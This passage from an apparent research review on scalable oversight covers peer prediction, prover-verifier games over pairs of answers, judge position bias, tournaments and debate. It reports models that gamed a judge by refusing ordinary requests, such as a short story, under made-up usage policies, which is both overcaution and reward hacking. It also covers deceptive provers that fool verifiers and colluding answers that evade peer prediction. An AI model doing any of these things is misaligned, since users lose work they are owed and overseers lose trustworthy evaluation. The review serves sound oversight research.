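
Suppose the target answer is that Shawna's father is 45, and the expert first gives this answer a probability of 20%. After reading an honest solution, the expert might raise the probability to 60%, and the source would score about 1.6, using base-2 logarithms. If the expert instead reads the misleading solution that ends in 75 and lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −1.

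The expert only has to predict one text from another, which a very small model can do to some extent, without solving the problem or deciding which answer is right. The method relies on informed answers being good predictors of other answers. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong is little help in predicting what a knowledgeable person would write.

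Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with ordinary model judges, which read an answer and rate it. The participants were copies of a single model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to deceive. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judges' ratings were worse than random guesses at telling which copies were honest. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The judges weren't trained against deception, so a verifier trained in the game might not fail at the same ratio.

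In another experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The scores came from an expert with 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters.

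The theory behind the method makes strong assumptions. In its basic form, all the participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers from everyone are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so Qiu and colleagues prove another theorem for priors that differ within limits. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, with at least this many of each:

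$$16\,r\,\log\!\left(r+\frac{N}{\delta}\right), \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{I+L}{\epsilon}$$

Here $I$ limits how far one answer can shift the probability of another, and $L$ limits how far two priors can differ, both expressed as logarithms of ratios. $N$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most that anyone can gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 5\%$ and both limits corresponding to a factor of about 2.7, the formula requires 284 participants and 284 experts for a multiple-choice question with four options. For written answers of up to about a thousand characters, it requires more than 300,000 of each.

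Fewer may be enough in practice, since the training experiment worked with four participants and one expert. The theorem can't explain this, so the evidence for using the method on this scale comes only from the experiments.

Neither theorem covers collusion, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Both concern whether one participant could gain by lying while the others are honest. If all the participants swapped yes and no, and the experts knew about it, each answer would predict the others just as well as before, so the scores would stay the same. The participants don't have to coordinate, either. If most of them share a misconception, an answer that repeats it will predict the other answers well.

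In the training experiment, only one of the four participants was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest. Provers in a prover-verifier game would be a harder case because the helpful and deceptive roles share the same weights, and several solutions from the deceptive role could easily contain the same error and support one another.

Peer-prediction scores are also relative. They rank answers to the same question, so a developer can use them to choose the better of two answers but not to find out whether either is correct. Qiu and colleagues suggest combining many such rankings into an overall rating for each model, like the Elo ratings of chess players.

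## Turning the game into a comparison of two candidates

Often people only need to know which of two answers is better, not whether either is right. An editor picks between two summaries, and a laboratory with money for one experiment picks between two proposals. The game should be able to handle such choices. Kirchner and colleagues write that their method is general as long as the final answers come from a finite set of labels, and "A is better" and "B is better" form such a set. They name human preference data as one area they would like to try next.

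### Three uses of a pair

Researchers use the word "pairwise" for arrangements that differ in what the verifier reads.

| Arrangement | What the verifier reads | What it returns | Can the order of the candidates matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs | One solution | A score | No |
| Judging side by side | Both candidates | The better one, or a score for each | Yes |
| Arguing over a pair | Both candidates and an argument for one of them | Whether that one is better | Yes |

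Kirchner and colleagues train their verifier on pairs of solutions, but it scores each solution alone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) likewise treats scoring one response and making a forced choice between two as different behaviours of a judge, which researchers have to measure separately.

A judge may see both candidates even when it scores each one separately, though. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show a model two attempts at a task in one prompt and ask it to score each out of 20 in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*.

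Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mid-Harness* that a judge scoring candidates separately has to place very different candidates on one scale, and that a candidate that looks reasonable alone may be worse than another. They add that showing the judge two candidates together gives it a shared reference and draws its attention to the difference between them, but comparing many candidates this way takes many more calls to the model.

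A contest problem in Guan and Du (2026), *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, shows why the difference is useful. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product greater than 20, with rotations counted as different. Candidates A and B both find that 7 must stand between 1 and 2, and that each of the two ways to do this leaves four orders for the other numbers. A adds 4 and 4 and answers 8. B also multiplies by the seven places where the 7 can stand and gets 56, which is correct. A's solution looks finished when read alone, but comparing it with B's makes the missing factor of 7 easy to notice.

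### The rules

In the comparison game, a prover also argues for one of the candidates. A round could go like this:

1. The researchers pick a question $x$ with two candidates, A and B, and a hidden label $y$ that names the better one. They put the candidates in random order.
2. They assign the prover a side $s$. The helpful prover gets the better candidate and the deceptive prover gets the worse one.
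3. The prover reads the question and both candidates and writes an argument $z$ for its side.
4. The verifier reads everything except the label and gives a probability $v(s,z)$ that the prover's side is the better one. Above 50%, it accepts the argument. Below 50%, its verdict is for the other candidate.
5. The prover's reward rises with $v$. The verifier's loss depends on how far $v$ is from the truth.

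Write $\bar y$ for the worse candidate and $h$ for the helpful prover's argument. The two properties become:

- *Completeness*: in every comparison, $v(y,h) = 1$.
- *Soundness*: in every comparison and for every argument $z$ that a prover of the kind considered can write, $v(\bar y,z) = 0$.

This is close to the original game of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover argues for "yes" whatever the truth is. If there are no ties, exactly one of the questions "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" has the answer yes. A good argument should convince the verifier to say yes to that question, and no argument should convince it to say yes to the other.

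The equilibrium theorem of Kirchner and colleagues also applies to the comparison game, with the question and the two candidates together treated as the problem, and the side and the argument together as the solution. The theorem still assumes that some available verifier makes no errors.

Assigning sides simplifies the reward used in training. In the maths game, the reward had to get the prover both to give the answer its role required and to be convincing, and these aims conflicted. Here the researchers have already fixed the prover's answer, so the verifier's score alone is a suitable reward.

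The drawback is that the helpful prover never learns to tell which candidate is better. During training the researchers always give it the label, but a user doesn't have one to give. The user could let the prover choose a side, but training it to choose well brings back the old conflict in the reward. The user could instead ask for an argument on each side and see which one the verifier finds more convincing. This is a debate if the verifier reads the two arguments together, but still consultancy if it reads them separately, even though it sees both candidates each time.

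### One wrong answer to defend

In a maths problem, the deceptive prover can pick any wrong number, so it can look for the one that is easiest to defend. It also needs the right answer in order to avoid it, so Kim and Lee put that answer in its prompt. In a comparison, there is only one wrong answer, and the prover's assignment specifies it. In the circle problem, the prover has to defend 8, perhaps by claiming that turning the circle doesn't produce a new arrangement. A verifier that rereads the question will detect that this is false.

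Having no choice of answer should make it harder for a prover to deceive the verifier, but questions of judgement make it easier. An argument for a wrong number has to contain a false step, whereas an argument for the worse of two job applicants can be entirely true if it describes the applicant's real strengths and leaves out the reason not to hire them. A verifier that only looks for errors will miss this kind of deception, so it also has to notice what the argument leaves out.

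Guessing also works much better in comparisons. A verifier choosing at random picks the better of two candidates half the time, whereas a guess at the answer to a maths problem is almost always wrong. An accuracy of 60% on comparisons is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

### Swapping the order

A verdict shouldn't depend on which candidate comes first. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test in which models compare chatbot answers that contain advertising, states that when the candidates are swapped, verdicts for A and B should swap too and ties should stay ties. Its eight judges broke this rule 31% of the time on average, and even the most consistent judge broke it 24% of the time. A verifier that scores each candidate separately can't break the rule, because its input has no order.

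Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models as judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a collection of paired answers with a reference verdict. Swapping the order of the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 32% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model. The researchers call such a change a position flip. The models were set up to give the same output to the same prompt, and no verdict changed when the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the original order. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

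Most judges have some randomness, so a fair test compares how often verdicts change after a swap with how often they change when the same question is repeated. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), where models judge edited images, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% when it got the identical question again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses "flip rate" for disagreement among identical repeats, which is easy to confuse with reversals after a swap.

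Judges also differ in which position they favour and by how much. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts how often a judge of summaries changed its verdict when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second both times in 68 cases and the first both times in 38. A single correction for all judges would therefore make some of them worse.

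The usual test is to show every pair in both orders and average the accuracy. Weng and Huang (2026) do this in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* with models that decide which of two statements fits a video. In one experiment, GLM-4.5V, answering without written reasoning, chose "A" all 240 times and so scored exactly 50%. If each pair had been shown in only one order, the model's score would have depended on how often the right statement came first.

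A judge that always answers "A" and one that guesses both average 50%, so Weng and Huang add a stricter measure called paired success. They show the model the same two statements in the same order with two different videos, chosen so that each statement is right for one of them. The model succeeds only if it picks the right statement for both videos. Guessing gives 25% and a constant answer gives 0%. GLM-4.5V scored 0%. A test that requires the right verdict in both orders of a single comparison has the same baselines and measures position bias directly.

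A little algebra shows what the flips cost. On a pair that flips, one order gives the right verdict and the other gives the wrong one, so the average accuracy there is exactly 50%. If a share $f$ of pairs flip and the judge is right on a share $a$ of the others, its accuracy over both orders is

$$(1-f)\,a + \frac{f}{2}$$

Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order of the candidates is swapped, and gets 65% of the other pairs right. Its accuracy averaged over both orders is 59%, and it is right in both orders on 39% of pairs.

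Guan and Du ask for each verdict in both orders, keep it if the two agree, and otherwise toss a coin. For a judge with no randomness, this gives the same expected accuracy as asking once in a random order, 59% in the example, but takes twice as many judge calls. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) just randomises the order. Asking twice is useful when someone treats disagreement as a warning. In the tests by Shaik and colleagues, the judges' original verdicts were right on 60–69% of the stable pairs but only 47–51% of those that flipped. Leaving the unstable pairs undecided makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but, as *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out, doesn't resolve the unstable ones.

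Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict flips without asking the judge twice. They trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations from just before its verdict. Its AUC for telling flipping pairs from stable ones was between 0.62 and 0.85. They didn't test whether this saves computing power in practice.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about flips. Judges are most inconsistent on pairs of nearly equal quality, and those pairs often matter least for ranking a set of candidates. This is less reassuring for oversight than for comparing chatbots, because a wrong solution with one well-hidden flaw can look nearly as good as a right one.

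The researchers have to randomise the order of the two candidates independently of the label and the prover's role. If the better candidate came first more often, the verifier could learn to favour the first position. They can also guarantee that there is no position bias by averaging the verifier's probability over both orders. This doubles the compute needed for each judgement, and a training run already needs a great many judgements.

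### What to do with ties

Sometimes two candidates are equally good, and sometimes the judge can't decide. Researchers handle this in several ways:

- Guan and Du let each judge answer "no preference" and ignore those answers when they count the votes. A tied vote goes to a coin toss.
- Kang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each candidate. If the judge's reply is unusable, they leave the comparison out.
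- Weng and Huang count ties as wrong when a model has to choose between two statements.

The way ties are scored can change a result considerably. Suppose a judge gets 60 comparisons right and 20 wrong, and calls another 20 ties. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as wrong, 70% if each counts as half right, and 75% if they are excluded.

Some ties come from coarse scoring. When Kwok and colleagues had a model score attempts at programming tasks in whole numbers, 27% of comparisons were ties. They reduced the number of ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking only the likeliest score. If the model splits its probability between 14 and 15 for one attempt and puts all of it on 15 for the other, the averages differ even if 15 is the likeliest score for both.

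Real ties also break the rule that rejecting A means choosing B, because the verifier should reject arguments for both candidates when neither is better. The simplest solution is to train only on pairs with a clear winner. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, kept only pairs that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Training only on clear winners, however, gives the verifier no practice with close calls. The verifier could instead be allowed to abstain, but then someone has to count the abstentions, because a verifier that always abstains never accepts a bad argument.

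### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A verifier accepts 85% of the arguments for the better candidate and 35% of those for the worse one, and it reads equal numbers of both. Rejecting an argument for the worse candidate is a right verdict, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12(0.85) + \tfrac12(1-0.35) = 0.75$$

Now the deceptive prover trains against this verifier until it gets 60% of its arguments accepted. The accuracy falls to

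$$\tfrac12(0.85) + \tfrac12(1-0.60) = 0.625$$

The verifier has lost half of its advantage over a coin toss, although it treats honest arguments as before. If it could pick the better candidate 65% of the time without reading any argument, then the prover's arguments raised its accuracy at first and now lower it. If it accepted arguments for both sides 85% of the time, its accuracy would be 50%, because its verdict would no longer depend on which candidate was better.

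The change would barely show in a test where most arguments are honest. If nine in ten arguments are for the better candidate, accuracy falls only from 83% to 80.5%.

A user who doesn't know the label can ask for an argument on each side and have the verifier read them separately. If its errors on the two arguments are independent, the results are:

| What the verifier accepts | Before | After better deception |
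|---|---|---|
| Only the argument for the better candidate | 55% | 34% |
| Only the argument for the worse candidate | 5% | 9% |
| Both arguments | 30% | 51% |
| Neither argument | 10% | 6% |

A user who acts only when the verifier accepts exactly one argument gets a usable verdict in about 60% of comparisons, and 91% of those verdicts are right. After the deceptive prover improves, these figures fall to 43% and 79%. The user can't see the fall in accuracy, but can see that the verifier now accepts both arguments half the time, which can't be right if one candidate is better. These figures assume that the verifier's errors on the two arguments are independent, which probably isn't true in practice, since a comparison that is hard from one side is likely to be hard from the other. But the user can still track the share of contradictory verdicts as a warning sign without needing labels.

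### From pairs to a ranking

Developers often have a model produce several candidates and keep the best. Kang and colleagues do this with the commands an AI agent is about to run on a computer. Judging eight candidates takes one call if the judge sees the whole list, eight calls if it scores each candidate alone, and $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ calls if it compares every pair.

Suppose one of the eight is the best, and the verifier gets each comparison right with probability 75%, independently of the others. The chance that the best candidate wins all seven of its comparisons is

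$$0.75^7 \approx 0.13$$

The best candidate can still come first without winning every comparison, but its average lead is small, at 5.25 wins to the second-best candidate's 4.75.

In a knockout, candidates meet in pairs and the losers drop out. Eight candidates need only seven matches, and the best one has to win three:

$$0.75^3 \approx 0.42$$

A knockout can use the saved calls to make each match more reliable. If five independent judges vote on every match, which takes 35 calls in total, the majority is right 90% of the time and the best candidate wins the knockout 72% of the time.

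In a knockout, one bad verdict can eliminate a strong candidate early. Guan and Du, who use knockouts, found that redrawing the bracket at random made little difference. On most of their problems several candidates were correct, so losing one did no harm. The 42% figure applies when only one candidate is good.

Another way to save calls is to let each candidate meet only a few of the others. *OpenDeepThink* compares each one with four random opponents. Counting wins is then unfair, because some candidates draw weaker opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by finding scores for which every candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If candidate $i$ won $w_i$ of its comparisons, then

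$$\sum_{j} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = w_i$$

where the sum runs over the opponents it met. Take a candidate that won two of four comparisons against opponents with a score of 1. Its predicted chance in each has to be 50%, so its own score is also 1. Another candidate won three of four against opponents with a score of −1. It needs a chance of 75%, which means a lead of 1.1 and a score of 0.1. The candidate with fewer wins ranks higher. If every candidate meets every other one once, this correction changes nothing and the scores give the same order as the number of wins.

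Bradley-Terry scores can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Guan and Du checked groups of three candidates and found that, for each judge, 89–98% of the groups contained no such cycle. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would avoid a cycle 75% of the time, so these results are less impressive than they look.

Kwok and colleagues designed a cheaper tournament for larger groups:

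1. They arrange the $N$ candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for one position cancels out on average.
2. The $k$ candidates with the best results become pivots.
3. Every other candidate meets every pivot, and the pivots meet one another.
4. The candidate with the highest average result over all its comparisons wins.

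The number of comparisons is

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 100 candidates and four pivots, the formula gives 490 comparisons, against 4,950 for all pairs. With eight candidates and four pivots, it gives 30, more than the 28 possible pairs, because it counts some pairs twice. Kang and colleagues skip the repeats and need 22 to 25 comparisons, only three to six fewer than comparing all pairs.

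Each comparison in this tournament splits a win between the two candidates. To set the split, Kwok and colleagues rescale the judge's scores to between 0 and 1 and put the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference can't exceed 1, so even the most one-sided comparison gives one candidate 0.73 of a win and the other 0.27. These fractions reflect the margin between the candidates, not the probability that the verdict is right.

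### Errors that repeat

All these calculations assume independent errors. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), which has a model judge each pair four times and averages the scores, notes that the benefit of repetition depends on how closely the calls are related. Guan and Du measured this with two sets of five votes. In one, the same judge answered one general question five times. In the other, each vote concerned a different aspect of the solution, such as its logic. Repeated votes on the general question mostly shared the same errors, so five of them beat a single vote by only 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on the four test sets with right and wrong answers. On the same test sets, votes on five aspects beat the five repeats by 2 to 13 points.

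A deceptive prover makes this much worse, because it plants an error in a candidate and the error goes wherever the candidate goes. Return to the eight candidates and suppose that each of the seven inferior ones has a 25% chance of containing a flaw the verifier can't see. A candidate with such a flaw beats the best one every time they meet, and the others always lose to it. The verifier is still right in 75% of the best candidate's comparisons on average. But the best candidate can now win only if none of the other seven has a hidden flaw, and the chance of that is again

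$$0.75^7 \approx 0.13$$

This also holds for a knockout, where the figure was 42% when errors were independent. Five votes per match don't help either, because all five judges miss the same flaw.

Even 13% is optimistic if the prover has trained against this verifier, because it can then give every wrong candidate a flaw that the verifier misses. Arguments have the same problem, since a prover that finds a persuasive case for a bad candidate can reuse it against all seven opponents.

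The consistency checks would not reveal any of this. A verifier that can't see a flaw will prefer the flawed candidate in both orders, so swapping the order won't expose the mistake. Its preferences need not contain cycles, and the Bradley-Terry model will fit them well while giving the flawed candidate a high score.

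## Evidence from tasks of comparison

No published experiment appears to train helpful and deceptive provers to argue over a pair of candidates. Even in the recent game by Kim and Lee, the verifier judges one solution at a time. The evidence on the comparison game therefore comes from closely related studies. In some, a judge compares two answers without hearing any arguments, while others include a critic that argues but do not train any of the models.

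### Looking for pairs that a judge gets wrong

The most closely related work that involves training searches for a judge's mistakes. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) study preference models, which estimate the probability that people would prefer the first of two responses to a question. They want to find pairs where people clearly prefer one response and the preference model favours the other. They cannot check this during training because no person has judged the new responses, so they train several preference models and use the disagreement among them as a substitute.

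Two language models then play against each other. The leader writes a response to a question, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative. The follower earns more when the preference models' predictions vary more, and the leader earns more when they vary less. Suppose three preference models give the leader's response a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being the better one. The variance is

$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0^2 + 0.4^2}{3} \approx 0.11$$

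If all three had given it 90%, the variance would be 0 and the follower would earn nothing, even if people preferred the follower's response.

On new questions, the trained players produced more pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict than the untrained players did. The experiments were small and used a synthetic judge in place of people. Formenti and colleagues see such pairs as candidates for human labeling, which would focus this expensive work on cases where the preference models are weakest.

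Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find an error that all the preference models share. In the comparison game, the label decides which candidate the deceptive prover defends, so the prover would get the most reward from such an error. The players in Formenti and colleagues' method also write the candidates themselves and never argue for them.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) provides some theory for the case with arguments. It considers a learner that must choose the better of two opaque models with help from two competing provers, only one of them honest. The paper proves that the learner can choose far more accurately than it could with similar resources and one prover or none. To do as well with a single prover, it would need to know the right output for almost every possible input.

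The learner needs help because the two models may differ on only one input in a million. A random sample will almost never contain such an input, but someone who knows where the models differ can point to one. The learner still has to look up the right output for a few inputs, which isn't possible for questions such as which of two research proposals is better.

### Comparing a model's answer with an expert's

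*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a game for tasks where no program can check an answer but experts have written many good ones. One language model is trained to play two roles. As the *policy*, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the *critic*, it reads the policy's answer and an expert's, and tries to tell which is the expert's.

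In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy gets 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". This works badly once the policy gets good, because the critic has no other answer to compare with. If the policy writes as well as the expert, the critic can only guess. Equally good answers then get 1 or 0 at random, and training makes the answers that happened to get 1 more likely. Cai and colleagues found that the policy's rewards became very noisy and training became unstable.

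RARO's critic instead sees both answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. For the maths problems, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that sees both answers but must choose one still has to guess when they are equally good, so it is also allowed to call a tie. A critic that is 52% sure which answer is the expert's expects 0.52 from choosing and gets 0.55 from a tie, so it should call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. Ties also make the policy's rewards steadier. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 tie with the expert's answer, they all earn 0.6 and training doesn't change the policy.

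Similarly, Guan and Du allow "no preference" in their tournaments because forcing a choice between two correct or two incorrect solutions only adds noise.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied maths problems. In the third task, the model writes a poem from a prompt, and GPT-5 judges whether the poem is better than a published one on the same theme.

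| Task and model size | Before training | Imitating the expert | RARO | Training with a program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the published one, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, where a critic can check an answer with a little arithmetic, RARO performs nearly as well as training with a checking program. It falls further behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer often requires solving the problem.

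Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| Critic trains only on the latest answers | 35.4% |

The tie appears to add 2.7 points of accuracy. But each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so if their errors are independent, the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, as large as the tie's apparent effect. The evidence for comparing two answers is stronger, because the accuracy gap is wider and the policy's rewards were visibly noisier without the comparison. The exact size of the tie rewards mattered little, as accuracy on validation problems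 stayed between 40% and 42% when Cai and colleagues varied it.

The result in the last row of the table resembles a lesson from the prover-verifier game, where each new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers. In RARO, half of the critic's comparisons come from earlier in training. Without them, the policy went back to tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's rewards began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually labeled every comparison a tie. On the poems, rewards swung even with the full method.

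In the full method, the critic came to call a tie on about 70% of the maths comparisons. The trained policy got only 41% of the test problems right. If it did about as well in training, then at least 29 of every 100 comparisons were ties between the expert's right answer and a wrong one. The critic presumably couldn't identify the right answer, and a tie had a higher expected reward than a guess. The policy still received a reward of 0.6 for each of those wrong answers. A tie can therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that the critic couldn't identify the better one, and a game meant for oversight would have to distinguish these cases.

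The critic did learn something about correctness. Cai and colleagues used it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's answers, with four votes per match, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. Every pair in training had included an expert's answer, but the policy wrote all the answers in the tournament, so a critic that could only recognise the expert's style would not have helped.

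RARO is limited as evidence for the comparison game because the critic's labels show who wrote each answer, not which answer is better. If the policy wrote a better answer than the expert, the critic would lose its reward for choosing it. That is acceptable for teaching a small model to work like an expert, but scalable oversight concerns models that may surpass experts. RARO also has no role that is rewarded for being wrong. The policy tries to fool the critic, but it can do that by giving a good answer.

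### A judge that learns from a stronger judge

Where there is neither an answer key nor an expert's answer, developers often take labels from a strong model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what this leads to. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, whose verdicts counted as correct by definition. The experiment had three stages:

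1. The gold-standard judge graded responses to a wide range of requests.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained to reproduce its grades.
3. These small judges supplied the reward for training other models, and the gold-standard judge graded the results on 1,000 new requests.

Most of the small judges scored one response at a time, from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues also tested judges that compared two responses, but they made scoring the default because comparisons need much more computing power in training. Scoring a batch of eight responses takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair would take 28.

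Some small judges gave their verdict immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. On a fixed set of test responses, both kinds of trained judge agreed with the gold-standard judge about equally well.

Models trained on rewards from judges that didn't reason received increasingly high scores from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually began to fall, a typical case of reward hacking. Models trained on rewards from reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold-standard judge as well. Reasoning had the same advantage with pairwise judges.

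Liu and colleagues read the responses behind this apparent success and found that the models had learned to refuse the request by claiming it broke a usage policy. The models then made up a policy to fit the request and ended by assessing their own refusal as appropriate. The gold-standard judge gave such responses high marks, even though someone who had asked for a short story would not get one. Liu and colleagues had already seen responses written to win high scores in preliminary runs, and had added a rule and some formatting safeguards against them to the judges' instructions.

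The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training, so comparing two responses evidently doesn't protect a judge from this kind of deception. Arena-Hard-V2 is a popular test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. In its creative writing section, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A Llama model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge outranked several leading models of the time on both creative writing and hard prompts.

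This is a failure of soundness, because a small model found a family of bad responses that a judge 15 times its size accepted. A verifier's greater ability therefore doesn't guarantee soundness. Its agreement with a trusted judge on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee it either, since the two kinds of small judge did almost equally well on that measure.

More rounds of training wouldn't necessarily help, because repeated training can remove only the weaknesses that the labels expose. It helps in the prover-verifier game because the labels expose convincing wrong solutions. In this experiment, however, the labels come from the gold-standard judge, which approves of the made-up policies, so another round would train the next small judge to approve of them too.

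Liu and colleagues also found that the small judges needed access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and that giving the other judges grading criteria written by the gold-standard judge was not a substitute. One explanation is that a closer copy of a judge shares more of its blind spots, so a model that trains against the copy learns to exploit the original. If so, making a small judge imitate the gold-standard judge more closely would worsen this exploitation.

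These findings also cast some doubt on RARO's poetry result, which depends entirely on GPT-5's verdicts. RARO didn't train against GPT-5, so there is less reason to suspect a trick, but the Llama model hadn't trained against GPT-4.1 either.

### When a critic helps an untrained judge

Unlike the experiments so far, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the judge an argument to read. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a problem, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge doesn't compare two candidates, and the experiment involves no training.

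In this version of consultancy, the judge reads the problem, the answer and the proposer's defence of the answer. In debate, the judge also reads arguments from a critic, which can agree or disagree with the answer. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an assigned position. This makes consultancy a fairer baseline than in older experiments, where the consultant often had to argue for an answer it wouldn't have given.

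The problems were 976 programming contest tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge by its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge that approves everything has a macro-F1 of only 33%.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved by the stronger model | Solved by the judge | Gain from debate over consultancy |
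|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two results could easily be chance. The first depends on the prompt, and with a simpler one the gain was 7.3 points.

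Where debate helped, it mostly led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. Compared with consultancy, the share of wrong answers accepted (the soundness error) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers rejected (the completeness error) hardly changed. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because a one-sided defence makes the judge more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the answer is right. The gain over a judge that reads only the problem and the answer may therefore be smaller.

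Elasky and colleagues attribute the two failures to two unmet conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In both failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judges also did much less checking after the critic had raised an objection, which they treated as an opinion to summarise.

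A gap in problem-solving ability isn't enough to make a model a useful critic. Qwen3.5-35B solves 13 percentage points more of the programming problems than Qwen3-4B but didn't help it as a critic, while the 122B model solves only 8.5 points more than the 35B model and helped it greatly. The experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters, because it has only five pairings and the two conditions always failed together. Elasky and colleagues present the rule as a hypothesis and leave open whether it holds in areas where no program can check the answers.

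Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and the judge got most of the benefit from a single critique written before the critic had read any rebuttal. This is mildly encouraging for the comparison game, where the verifier reads only one argument, though rebuttals might still matter in training.

The critics in this experiment were fallible but had no incentive to mislead. A deceptive prover would have the same advantage over the judge and would use it to get the wrong candidate accepted. This would be easy if the judge accepted critics' claims without checking them.

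The first condition is also harder to meet for questions of judgement. A critic can find an input that makes a program fail even if it can't fix the program, but to argue usefully about two research proposals, it must be able to identify the better one.

### Experts who disagree

TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

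Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

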